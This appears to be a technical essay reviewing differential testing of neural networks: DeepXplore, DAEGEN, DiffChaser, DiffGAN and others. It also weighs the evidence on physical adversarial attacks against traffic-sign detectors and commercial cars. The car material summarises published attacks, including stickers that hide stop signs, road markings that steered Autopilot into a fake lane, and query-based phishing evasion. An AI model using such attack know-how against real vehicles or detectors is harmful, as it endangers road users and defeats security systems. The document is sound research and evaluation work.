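In October 2017 the Illinois group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which found that two standard detectors still recognised stop signs that another team had made to fool a classifier. The group saw no evidence of a pattern that could fool a detector in varying conditions. Two months later, three of its members made patterns that fooled both detectors, including on physical objects, though the patterns needed large alterations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples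 that Fool Detectors*).

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that caused detectors to ignore a real stop sign or to see one that wasn't there. A person would probably notice the alterations in *ShapeShifter* (2018), but would still recognise the stop sign. Physical adversarial examples therefore work under varied conditions, but the ones that fool detectors are no longer subtle.

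### What attackers do instead

If the alteration can be visible, an attacker has easier options than computing it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they are free to submit. Some need to preserve the content of a particular input. For instance, a person who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to escape automatic detection, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers and malware writers can build their input from scratch as long as it delivers its payload, and a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

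Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a realistic attacker who must start from a given input and change it so little that nobody can tell, but they found no compelling example. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

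This criticism applies fully to adversarial difference-inducing inputs, which also start from a given seed and stay within a limit ε. But the criticism is about security, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small alterations. An engineer who wants to find faults before an accident doesn't need to assume a motivated attacker, but still needs some reason to think that similar inputs will occur.

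In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose network detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

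They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues rightly don't claim to have proved the statement in their title. Their sample included only pages the phishing detector was uncertain about, so it could not contain the most successful attacks, which the detector would have confidently classified as harmless.

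More recent work hasn't changed this conclusion much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on networks that detect intruders in computer systems, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade these networks. It treats blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the more practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can run a similar search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best. DAEGEN also searches this way, so the lack of gradients in real attacks is no argument against it, though the number of queries it needs and the availability of simpler tricks still count against it.

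### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers have also fooled commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving conditions. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes tests in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic.

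Success on one model of car doesn't show how common the weakness is, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent models from best-selling US brands. They drove each car at 5 miles per hour past stop signs or speed-limit signs with stickers meant to hide the signs from the detector. Because the cars' software is secret, they had computed the stickers on public networks and relied on transfer. Three attacks, two public networks and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they tried each three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research networks.

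Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is part of the reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it succeeds overall with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. If the chance of a false detection is 10% at each of the ten moments, this attack succeeds about 65% of the time.

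However, memory can't be the whole explanation. One of the four cars didn't store stop signs in memory, yet every attack on it failed. Both successful combinations were against a car that did store them.

These results fit poorly with the claim that disagreement makes the risk real. The stickers were made to fool a public network, and in separate checks they did so 60.5% to 98.7% of the time, depending on the attack. Whenever a sign fooled the public network but not the car, the two disagreed, and the car was right. In the two successful combinations, which were the dangerous cases, the public network and the car presumably both missed the sign, so comparing them would probably have shown no disagreement.

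Later stages of a driving system can also keep a detector's error from affecting the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks caused over 70% of objects to be misdetected but failed to affect a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites patches on the road surface that made automated lane-keeping leave the lane before a driver could react. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers displayed patterns on a phone screen in front of a physical test vehicle. Its average steering angle was normally close to zero, at 1.4 and 0.3 degrees in the two test locations. When the researchers displayed the patterns, the steering changed with each one, and the vehicle completed the full attack sequence in both locations.

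Researchers can use visible patterns to cause dangerous errors in some vehicles, but attacks that work on one car often fail on another, and there is still no good evidence that criminals have used them. It was fair to call the risk "arguable" in 2020, and it is still fair for alterations too small to notice.

### What a disagreement proves

Matos Júnior and colleagues don't explain why disagreement should settle whether the risk is real, but their remark that there is a problem "regardless of which network is incorrect" suggests the following argument. The altered input has exactly one right answer, and the two networks give different answers, so at least one of them is wrong.

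This reasoning is valid and needs no label, but a tester with only one network can also do without labels. DLFuzz, a tool that Matos Júnior and colleagues compare with DAEGEN, treats the network's answer to the seed as correct and looks for a small alteration that changes it. If the alteration doesn't change the right answer, the network must be wrong on at least one of the two images. The advantage of a second network is that the tester doesn't have to assume the alteration preserves the right answer.

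| Test | What the tester assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One network, labelled seed | The alteration keeps the seed's label | The tested network is wrong on the altered input |
| One network, unlabelled seed | The alteration doesn't change the right answer | The tested network is wrong on the seed or on the altered input |
| Two networks | The altered input has exactly one right answer | At least one of the two is wrong on the altered input |

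Comparing two networks helps when alterations are large, because the correct label may change. Suppose a search turns a handwritten 4 into a digit that anyone would read as a 9. A tester with one network sees its output change from "4" to "9" and records an error, although the network is right both times. If a second network still outputs "4" for the altered digit, the tester can conclude that one of the two is wrong without deciding whether the digit is still a 4. This is why DeepXplore can darken a whole image or cover part of it.

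Comparing two networks without a label supports a weaker conclusion, because the error may be only in the reference network. Working out which network is wrong usually requires a label after all.

### From an error to a risk

A risk depends on how likely something is to happen and how much harm it would do. A proof that one of two networks makes an error on a particular image doesn't establish either.

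When an input has one right label and two networks disagree on it, the input is an adversarial example for at least one of them. Any doubt about the risk of adversarial examples in general therefore applies to these inputs too, unless disagreement picks out the ones that are more likely to occur or to do damage, and nothing in the definition makes it do so. DAEGEN changes random pixels and keeps a change only if it improves the score, whereas the noise in a real camera isn't selected this way. Matos Júnior and colleagues ran their experiments on digital images, so the objection that Lu and colleagues raised against earlier attacks applies to theirs as well. Reproducing the altered road image would require getting the same pattern of pixels into the camera of a moving car.

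A disagreement between two networks doesn't give anyone a motive to attack, either. An attacker wants the network in the car to be wrong, regardless of what a reference network in a laboratory would output. An input that both networks get wrong is just as useful to the attacker, but it is useless if only the reference network gets it wrong.

Matos Júnior and colleagues cite two fatal crashes to show why testing matters. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck that, by their account, it had mistaken for bright sky, and in 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian it had failed to recognise. They write that testing against adversarial attacks could have prevented both crashes, but they offer no evidence for this. The crashes are good evidence that perception errors can kill, but these errors occurred on ordinary scenes, where nobody had altered the truck or the pedestrian.

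Whether an error does harm depends on the task and on the rest of the system. Confusing two breeds of duck in a photo collection hurts nobody. A steering network that is wrong about a single camera image may get the next one right, so the car's path depends on how long the error lasts. The steering example shows only one altered image, so it doesn't show whether the error would last.

The premise that the input has exactly one right answer can also fail. It is safest for files, since a program either does something malicious or doesn't, even if experts need time to find out. It is less safe for images, particularly because the search moves them towards the networks' decision boundaries, where some may look ambiguous to people too. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no single right label, and an image that has become noise has none. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*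 (2020) discusses experiments in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a machine would choose. For most of the images, their guesses were well above chance. This suggests that the machine's label sometimes has a basis that people can see, but it doesn't show that the images are ambiguous, because people were asked to predict the machine's answer rather than say what the picture showed.

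Several steering angles can be correct for the same input, so the gap between the two networks' angles in the steering example proves that at least one is wrong only if it is more than twice the allowed error.

### When the reference is the network that passed the tests

A different argument supports the claim by Matos Júnior and colleagues better than their own does. Suppose one network has passed a manufacturer's thorough tests, but the manufacturer installs another in its cars, such as a compressed copy. The test results apply to the installed network only as far as the two behave alike. If the first network is the reference and the installed one is the network under test, a disagreement proves that they behave differently on at least one input, so nobody can simply transfer the results.

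This argument holds even if the input has no single right answer, because two networks that differ on a meaningless image are still different networks. It also holds whichever network is right. If the installed network is wrong, it has a fault that the approved one lacked. If the installed network is right and the approved one was wrong, the installed network is still behaving in a way that nobody approved, and it may differ elsewhere for the worse. The problem in both cases is missing evidence, which doesn't necessarily mean danger.

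How much evidence is lost depends on what the manufacturer had shown. In the earlier toy case, the reference outputs "go" above 0.55 and the installed network does so above 0.50. Suppose an inspector has proved that the reference outputs "stop" for every number up to 0.52. At 0.51 the installed network outputs "go", so the proved property is false for that network. The two networks also disagree at 0.54, but the proof never covered that number, so this disagreement doesn't contradict anything the inspector had proved.

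A test score is much less sensitive to a disagreement on an altered image. Suppose the reference network labelled 99% of 10,000 ordinary photographs correctly. The altered image wasn't among them, so the installed network may score 99% as well, or better. To estimate its score from the reference network's, the tester needs to know how often the two networks disagree on those photographs. If they disagree on 0.5%, the installed network's accuracy must be between 98.5% and 99.5%.

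The argument works only if somebody has relied on the reference. Nobody has in DAEGEN's own setting, where the reference is a trained surrogate or a ready-made public network. When a surrogate disagrees with the network it imitates, the most likely explanation is that the imitation is imperfect. A public network may be excellent, but its quality was never a reason to trust the tested network, so a disagreement doesn't remove any reason to trust it. The same is true of the separately trained networks in DeepXplore.

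It also matters which of the two networks was approved. If the approved network is the one in use and the reference network is new and untested, a disagreement can cast doubt on the approval only if someone shows that the reference network is right.

The two networks may be an updated network and its previous version. If the previous version passed an inspection, a disagreement shows that the update behaves differently from the network that was inspected. The makers may have intended the change as a correction, but they still need new evidence for the inputs on which the behaviour has changed.

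## How are difference-inducing inputs found?

Two good networks disagree on few ordinary test images, so finding more disagreements requires a search. The search needs a way to alter an input and a score that measures whether the change has brought the networks closer to disagreeing. Published methods differ mainly in these two choices, which also determine how well the methods work on very similar networks and whether the inputs they find could occur in real use.

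### DeepXplore's search

DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled seed that all the networks put in the same class, *c*. It picks one network at random and tries to push it away from *c* while keeping the others there. To do this, it looks for an image *x* that maximizes

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

*F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* assigns to class *c*, and *j* is the network DeepXplore picked. The sum grows when the other networks assign a higher probability to the agreed label, and the middle term raises the score when network *j* assigns that label a lower probability. The last term is the output of a neuron *n* that no test input has activated so far.

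Suppose three classifiers give an image probabilities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 for the digit "3", and DeepXplore picks the third. With λ₁ = 1 and the last term left out, the score is 0.95 + 0.94 − 0.96 = 0.93. Altering the image so that the probabilities become 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30 raises the score to 1.48. The third network now probably outputs another digit, while the other two still output "3".

In each round, DeepXplore computes the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels, moves the image a step in that direction and runs all the networks again. It saves the image once their labels differ. Pei and colleagues can adjust four settings:

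- λ₁ sets how much lowering the picked network's confidence counts against keeping the others confident. They used 2 for detectors of malicious PDF files and 1 for everything else.
- λ₂ sets how much activating new neurons counts against finding a disagreement. They used 0.5 for detectors of malicious Android apps and 0.1 elsewhere.
- The step size *s* sets how far the image moves in each round. On ImageNet, DeepXplore took 9.3 seconds to find its first disagreement with a step of 0.01, about 1 second with a step of 10, and 6.7 seconds with a step of 100, which probably overshot.
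- The threshold *t* is the output above which a neuron counts as activated.

DeepXplore edits the gradient before each step, because following it freely would produce noise. To imitate a change of lighting, it averages the gradient over the whole image and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average. To imitate something blocking the lens, it applies the gradient only inside one small rectangle, which it can place anywhere. To imitate specks of dirt, it picks several tiny squares and only lets their pixels get darker. For Android apps, it only adds entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, so the app's code stays the same and the app loses no permission it needs.

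Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, road images with steering angles, PDF files and Android apps. Using 2,000 seeds for each network, they found 789 difference-inducing inputs for one of the PDF detectors, the lowest count, more than 1,960 for each of the three ImageNet classifiers, and 2,000 for each of the Android detectors. On average, the search took about a second per input on a laptop. The counts for the steering networks, 1,720 to 1,930, are harder to interpret because the score requires an agreed class *c*, which a steering angle doesn't have. Pei and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the score or how far apart two angles had to be to count as a disagreement.

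Researchers also used DeepXplore to find mislabelled training images. They trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". DeepXplore then generated images that the first network classified as "9" and the second as "1". By searching for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. This worked because they knew which two classes to examine, which someone with a real polluted dataset might not know.

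### Neuron coverage as a measure of testing

The last term in DeepXplore's score comes from an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests execute, because a line that never runs can hide a bug. This measure says little about a neural network, since nearly every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs executed 100% of the code for every network they tested. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input in a test set *T* activates:

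$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where *N* is the set of all neurons and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on the input *x*. The same ten inputs never covered more than about a third of the neurons.

Pei and colleagues defend neuron coverage by showing that different inputs activate different neurons. In one digit classifier with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. A test set with more kinds of digits therefore tends to have higher coverage. But a tester could get the same information by counting the classes in the test set, and these results don't show that higher coverage finds more errors.

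DeepXplore's other results give reasons to doubt that it does. The ordinary test set for the PDF detectors already covered 100% of the neurons, yet DeepXplore used seeds from that set to find hundreds of new disagreements for each detector. Full coverage can also be easy to reach. Leaving out the fully connected layers, whose neurons are hard to activate, DeepXplore covered all the remaining neurons of the digit classifiers in about seven seconds from nine seeds, and those of the ImageNet classifiers in about 45 seconds from 35 seeds. Once coverage reaches 100%, it can't be used to judge whether further tests are worthwhile.

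Pei and colleagues tested the effect of the coverage term by running DeepXplore on 2,000 digits with λ₂ set to 0 and then to 1, three times each. Including the term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They consider this a good trade because many disagreements may have the same cause, and they report that the term made the inputs more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the total change in pixel values between each generated image and its seed. This doesn't measure how much the generated images differ from each other, so a hundred copies of one heavily altered image would score well.

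*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) describes several measures that other researchers proposed as successors to a single threshold. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into bands and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside the range seen in training, and a third measures how unusual a whole pattern of activity is compared with the training data. These measures are less crude, but they still measure activity inside the network, so a tester needs separate evidence that this activity is related to errors.

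Two of the three terms in DeepXplore's score are about differences between networks, and the coverage term had a weight of only 0.1 in most experiments. Matos Júnior and colleagues are therefore unfair to say that DeepXplore focuses on neuron coverage and doesn't aim to explore how two models differ.

### DAEGEN's random changes

DeepXplore needs the weights of every network to compute its gradients. DAEGEN needs only their outputs, including the probability of the chosen class, and replaces the gradient with trial and error. It picks a random pixel, gives it a random new brightness, runs both networks on the result and computes a score:

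$$\Omega(x, x') = |f_1(x') - f_2(x')| - c\,\|x' - x\|$$

The score is the gap between the two networks' outputs on the altered image *x'*, minus a constant *c* (unrelated to the class *c* above) times the distance between *x'* and the seed *x*. In this method, called hill climbing, DAEGEN keeps a change if the score improves, and otherwise goes back to the previous image and tries another pixel. It stops when it finds a difference-inducing input or reaches its query limit.

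The constant *c* determines which changes DAEGEN keeps. Suppose a new pixel value widens the gap between the outputs from 0.02 to 0.05 but moves the image 0.5 away from the seed. With *c* = 0.02, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.04, so DAEGEN keeps the change. With *c* = 0.1, the score falls to 0, so DAEGEN rejects it. With *c* = 0, distance doesn't affect the score, so the image can drift any distance from the seed.

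Matos Júnior and colleagues evaluate the method by its search success rate, the share of seeds from which it finds a difference-inducing input. A rate of 99% means that the search found a disagreement near almost every seed. It does not measure how often the two networks would disagree in ordinary use. The rate depends on the query budget and on how far the search may stray from the seed.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, DAEGEN had an average success rate of 99.2% across ten pairs of classifiers. It used 950 queries on average, out of a budget of 10,000. Simba and Tremba needed only 559 and 424 queries but succeeded less often. DAEGEN's lowest rate, 97.7%, was for VGG16 and VGG19, the most similar pair. Several pairs' rates aren't whole percentages, as they would be if all 100 photographs were counted, so the calculation presumably left some out.

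Matos Júnior and colleagues compared DAEGEN with three versions of DeepXplore and with DLFuzz on handwritten digits and road images. They allowed DAEGEN up to 50,000 queries per seed.

| Method | Success on digits | Average distance | Success on road images | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, lighting | 73.2% | 14.0 | 36.6% | 90.1 |
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | 83.1% | 5.0 | 92.7% | 60.7 |
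| DeepXplore, dark specks | 62.4% | 1.0 | 7.0% | 25.8 |
| DLFuzz | 91.8% | 2.6 | not tested | not tested |
| DAEGEN | 100% | 6.7 | 100% | 7.1 |

DAEGEN was the only method that always succeeded, and it was the fastest, at 0.4 seconds per digit compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the others. But three of the four other methods produced digits closer to the seed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each changed pixel adds at most 1 to the squared distance, so DAEGEN's distance of 6.7 means it changed at least 45 of the 784 pixels, leaving visible specks on a small digit. Matos Júnior and colleagues explain that they had set DAEGEN to favour speed over closeness.

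Distance is also a poor way to compare these methods. Changing every pixel of a digit image by half the brightness range gives a distance of 14, about the average for DeepXplore's lighting changes. The digit may still be readable, and a camera can produce a similar image in bad light. DAEGEN's random specks give a much smaller distance but look less like anything a camera produces.

The 100% success rate on road images is hard to assess because Matos Júnior and colleagues don't say how far apart two steering angles had to be to count as a disagreement. If any difference counted, a 100% success rate was guaranteed.

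DLFuzz works with a single network, so its 91.8% is the share of seeds for which it changed that network's label. Matos Júnior and colleagues list this rate in the same column as the others, which measure something different, though they acknowledge that DLFuzz wasn't designed to find disagreements between networks.

Even the success rates for one tool vary between papers. Using lighting changes, Pei and colleagues found 1,720 differences from 2,000 seeds for one of their steering networks, or 86% if each seed counts once. For a network with the same design and name, Matos Júnior and colleagues report 21.2%. For the digit classifier LeNet-5, the later paper's rate is higher, at 79.6% compared with 41% in the original. Success rates evidently depend heavily on settings that the papers don't fully describe, so only large differences within one experiment are informative.

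### When the two networks are almost the same

All of these results come from comparing networks with different designs. Testers often want to compare a network with a slightly changed version of itself, which is harder because the two may disagree in only a tiny region of the input space.

Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1, their smallest digit classifier, on 60,000 images for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They then trained variants that differed from this original in the number of training images, filters or epochs. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. For each variant, they counted how many rounds DeepXplore needed on average, over 100 seeds, to find the first disagreement with the original.

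| What differed | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1 image: nothing found in 1,000 rounds | 10,000 images: 256.9 rounds |
| Filters in each layer | 1 filter: 69.6 rounds | 4 filters: 18.7 rounds |
| Training epochs | 5 epochs: 453.8 rounds | 40 epochs: 210 rounds |

DeepXplore found no differences between identical networks in 1,000 rounds, as expected. Pei and colleagues conclude that it is very good at finding differences even between networks with minute variations. Its results look better for the filter variants than for the rest of the table. But a network with one more or one fewer filter per layer has a different number of weights, so its training can't start from the same values and probably ends with quite different ones. The variant closest to a true near-copy differed by a single training image, and DeepXplore found no differences between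 it and the original.

The score makes near-copies difficult. With two networks and λ₁ = 1, the first two terms are the difference between the probabilities that the networks give to *c*. If the networks are nearly identical, this difference is close to zero for almost every image, so the search has hardly any gradient to follow. DAEGEN also scores the gap between outputs, so it should have the same difficulty, but Matos Júnior and colleagues didn't test it on near-copies.

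A large step can also jump over the whole region where the networks disagree, as an attack did in the earlier toy case. DeepXplore's lighting changes carry the same risk because they move the image back and forth along a single line from dark to bright.

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) searches for images that one network can barely classify, instead of scoring images by the gap between the two networks. The researchers reasoned that a compressed copy's decision boundary runs close to the original's, so inputs on which the two disagree must lie near both boundaries. DiffChaser's score is the difference between one network's highest and second-highest logits, the raw numbers that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. A difference near zero means that the image lies almost on the boundary. This score can guide the search even when the two networks are almost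 identical.

DiffChaser uses a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of the seed and selects those with the smallest gaps. It then swaps pixels between pairs of them, changes some pixels at random, and repeats. In every round it checks whether the two networks disagree on any of the images. If a phone doesn't expose the compressed copy's logits, DiffChaser can search using the original's logits and only the labels from the copy.

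Xie and colleagues made near-copies of three classifiers by rounding some or all of their weights from 32 bits to 16. They ran each method on 100 seeds for up to two minutes per seed. TensorFuzz, one of the competing methods, keeps any altered image that puts the network into a new internal state.

| Classifier | Weights rounded | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
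| LeNet-1 | all | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | all | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20 | all | 100% | 21% | 40% |

Gaps this large are convincing even though Xie and colleagues designed one of the three tools. They are also evidence about neuron coverage, since both methods that reward new internal activity did badly. The table doesn't show how much DiffChaser altered the images. Xie and colleagues define a limit on the change to each pixel but don't report its value. DeepXplore may have had tighter restrictions on how it could change an image.

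DiffChaser could also steer a disagreement towards a chosen wrong label. Xie and colleagues took one seed from each of ten classes and, for each of the nine other labels, tried to make exactly one of the two networks output that label. This worked in 77 of 90 cases for LeNet-5 and in all 90 for ResNet-20. ResNet-20, the larger network, needed about 7 rounds per disagreement, compared with 76 for LeNet-5, perhaps because rounding more weights causes a larger total difference.

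DiffChaser also found disagreements between networks and their versions converted for phones. With TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for Android, it found them for 98% to 100% of the seeds when the conversion reduced the networks to 8 bits, and for 4% to 18% when the conversion wasn't supposed to change the numbers at all.

### Searching only among plausible images

Kang and colleagues object to searches that change pixels directly. They argue that if a network fails because someone altered the pixels in one region of an image, it's unclear how to fix the fault or whether it matters, because such a change is unlikely in practice. Their example is DeepXplore, but the criticism applies more strongly to DAEGEN and DiffChaser, whose changes are plain noise.

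Kang and colleagues' tool SINVAD searches among images that a generative network can produce. It uses a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and to rebuild an image from it. SINVAD changes the code instead of the pixels. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues started from random values and searched for an image that would produce a chosen level of unusual activity in a digit classifier. Changing pixels and changing codes met the target about equally well, but changing pixels produced something like television static, while changing codes produced a recognisable digit. They also use this kind of search to find plausible images on which two networks differ.

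Aghababaeyan and colleagues built DiffGAN on a similar idea, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these images from real ones. The team trained its GAN on the two classifiers' test images, plus rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred and brightened versions of them. DiffGAN then uses a genetic algorithm to search for lists of 100 numbers that the generator turns into useful images, so it can find disagreements far from any existing example.

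The search pursues two goals at once. The first is divergence, measured as the Euclidean distance between the two networks' lists of probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ. Two lists with the same top class are always less than 1 apart, so adding 1 makes any image that causes a disagreement score higher than any that doesn't. The second goal is diversity, measured as the distance from the most similar group of disagreements found so far. Unlike Pei and colleagues' measure, this one compares the generated images with each other.

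Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran the search with one goal at a time to see what each contributes. For one pair of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, divergence alone produced 109,146 disagreements, many of them nearly the same. Diversity alone produced 14,538. The two goals together produced 80,700, which were almost as varied as those from diversity alone.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with DRfuzz, a tool for finding inputs that an updated network gets wrong although its previous version got them right. DRfuzz alters seed images with rules such as shifting or blurring, and favours the rules that have worked before. They adapted it to keep every kind of disagreement. DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements on average across eight pairs of classifiers and up to three hours of searching. For one pair of digit classifiers, it found about 5,000 in an hour, while DRfuzz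 found about 1,230. The same pair disagreed on only 82 of the 10,000 ordinary test images.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues left DFLARE, Tian and colleagues' tool for testing compressed classifiers, out of their comparison. DFLARE alters seed inputs by rules and favours the rules that have worked, but it stops at the first disagreement for each seed, so one run on a hundred seeds yields at most a hundred disagreements. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same seeds, it mostly produced near-duplicates. That is a good reason not to compare its totals with those of other tools, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a compressed copy can be made to disagree with the original near a given image.

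Searching with a generator doesn't guarantee plausible images. Three people inspected a sample of about 380 images from each search and decided by majority whether each one clearly showed a digit or object. They accepted 80% to 91% of DiffGAN's digits and 75% to 82% of DRfuzz's. For CIFAR-10, they accepted 71% and 78% of DiffGAN's images and 58% and 67% of DRfuzz's. About 9% to 29% of DiffGAN's disagreements were therefore on images with no clear right answer, even after two automatic filters had removed the worst.

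DiffGAN had the higher share in every comparison, though for one pair of digit classifiers the shares were only 80% and 79%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000001 for the digits as a whole, which overstates the evidence because they calculated it from 4,000 resampled percentages per method, all drawn from the same few hundred judgements for each pair. Resampling more often would have made the p-value even smaller without adding any new judgements.

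A generator also limits the search to features in its training data. It can combine them in new ways, but if none of its road images show a fallen traffic light, it is unlikely to produce one. DeepXplore's crude black rectangle has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on what anyone photographed.

### When many different answers are right

These methods rely on outputs that a program can compare, usually labels, but language models generate text. Two models asked to summarise the same letter will almost never choose the same words, so an exact comparison would count nearly every input as a disagreement, and a search would usually stop at its starting input without changing it. Even a single model can answer the same question differently each time, because the program that runs it usually picks each word partly at random. A tester therefore has to measure how often the tested model's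 answers to the same input differ before attributing a difference from a reference model to anything other than chance.

One solution is to ask only questions with a single short answer, such as multiple-choice questions or sums. The definition of label disagreement then applies unchanged. For longer answers, a person or another model has to decide whether two texts contradict each other, and this judge can make mistakes. Code is easier to compare because, if two models write programs for the same task, the tester can run both on the same inputs and check whether the results match, much as McKeeman did with compilers.

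Altering a question is also riskier than altering an image, because an edit as small as adding "not" can reverse the right answer. Comparing two models avoids this problem, as it does with images, provided the altered question still has only one right answer.

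## Which network is wrong, and what does agreement show?

A search can produce thousands of inputs on which two networks disagree, but it doesn't show which network needs fixing. To decide, a tester can run the inputs through more networks and go with the majority, trust one of the original two more, or show the inputs to people. When the two networks agree, they may be making the same error.

### Taking a majority vote

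With three or more networks, the tester can treat the majority label as correct. Software engineers do the same with ordinary programs in N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978. Several people write the same program separately, and a voter selects the majority output.

Voting works well if errors are independent, meaning that an error by one network makes an error by another no more likely. Suppose each of three networks is wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on only about 0.03% of inputs (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). But if all three make the same errors, the vote is wrong on 1% of inputs, the same as a single network, and every wrong vote is unanimous. Three classifiers can also choose three different labels, which leaves no majority.

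Majority votes need extra care when the input comes from a search. DeepXplore alters an input to push one network's prediction away from the others', so with three networks, that network is usually outvoted. This is the right result if the altered image still shows what the seed showed. But if the alteration has turned a 4 into a 9, the outvoted network may be the only one that is right.

### Trusting one network more

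If the reference network is much more reliable than the tested one, the tester can blame the tested network for every disagreement. Suppose the reference is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs and the two networks disagree on 5%. Then the reference is wrong in at most a fifth of the disagreements. This reasoning doesn't apply to inputs found by a search, because the search may have favored inputs that the reference gets wrong.

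Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how this rule distorts test scores. They graded language models on multiple-choice questions by treating another model's answers as correct. The judge model overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It particularly overrated some models from its own company.

A short calculation explains the pattern. The judge gives undeserved credit when both models choose the same wrong answer, and withholds deserved credit when only the other model is right. The error in the score is therefore

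$$\text{judged accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{only the judge is wrong})$$

A weak model is rarely right where the judge is wrong, so the last term is small and the score is too high. The term is large for a model better than the judge, which makes that model's score too low. A tester who always treats the reference as correct therefore cannot discover that the tested network is the better of the two.

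### Asking people

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made images on which two networks disagree and asked people what they saw. They compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits and seven trained on CIFAR-10 to find out which come closest to human vision. The same procedure can also settle which of two networks is wrong.

They gave each network a separate output for every class, so that it could report several digits in one image or none. To make an image that network *A* takes for a 7 and network *B* for a 3, they maximized

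$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where *p* is the probability a network gives that the digit is present. Suppose *A* gives 0.90 for "7" and 0.10 for "3", while *B* gives 0.80 for "3" and 0.15 for "7". The four terms are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the score is 0.80. If *B* also gave 0.90 for "7", the score would drop to 0.10. Golan and colleagues kept only images that scored at least 0.75.

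With separate outputs, a network doesn't have to choose a label for an image that shows nothing, as an ordinary classifier does. *B* is wrong if the image shows a 7, *A* is wrong if it shows a 3, and both are wrong if it shows neither. The disagreement therefore proves an error even when the image is meaningless, though it is less conclusive when people can't decide what the image shows.

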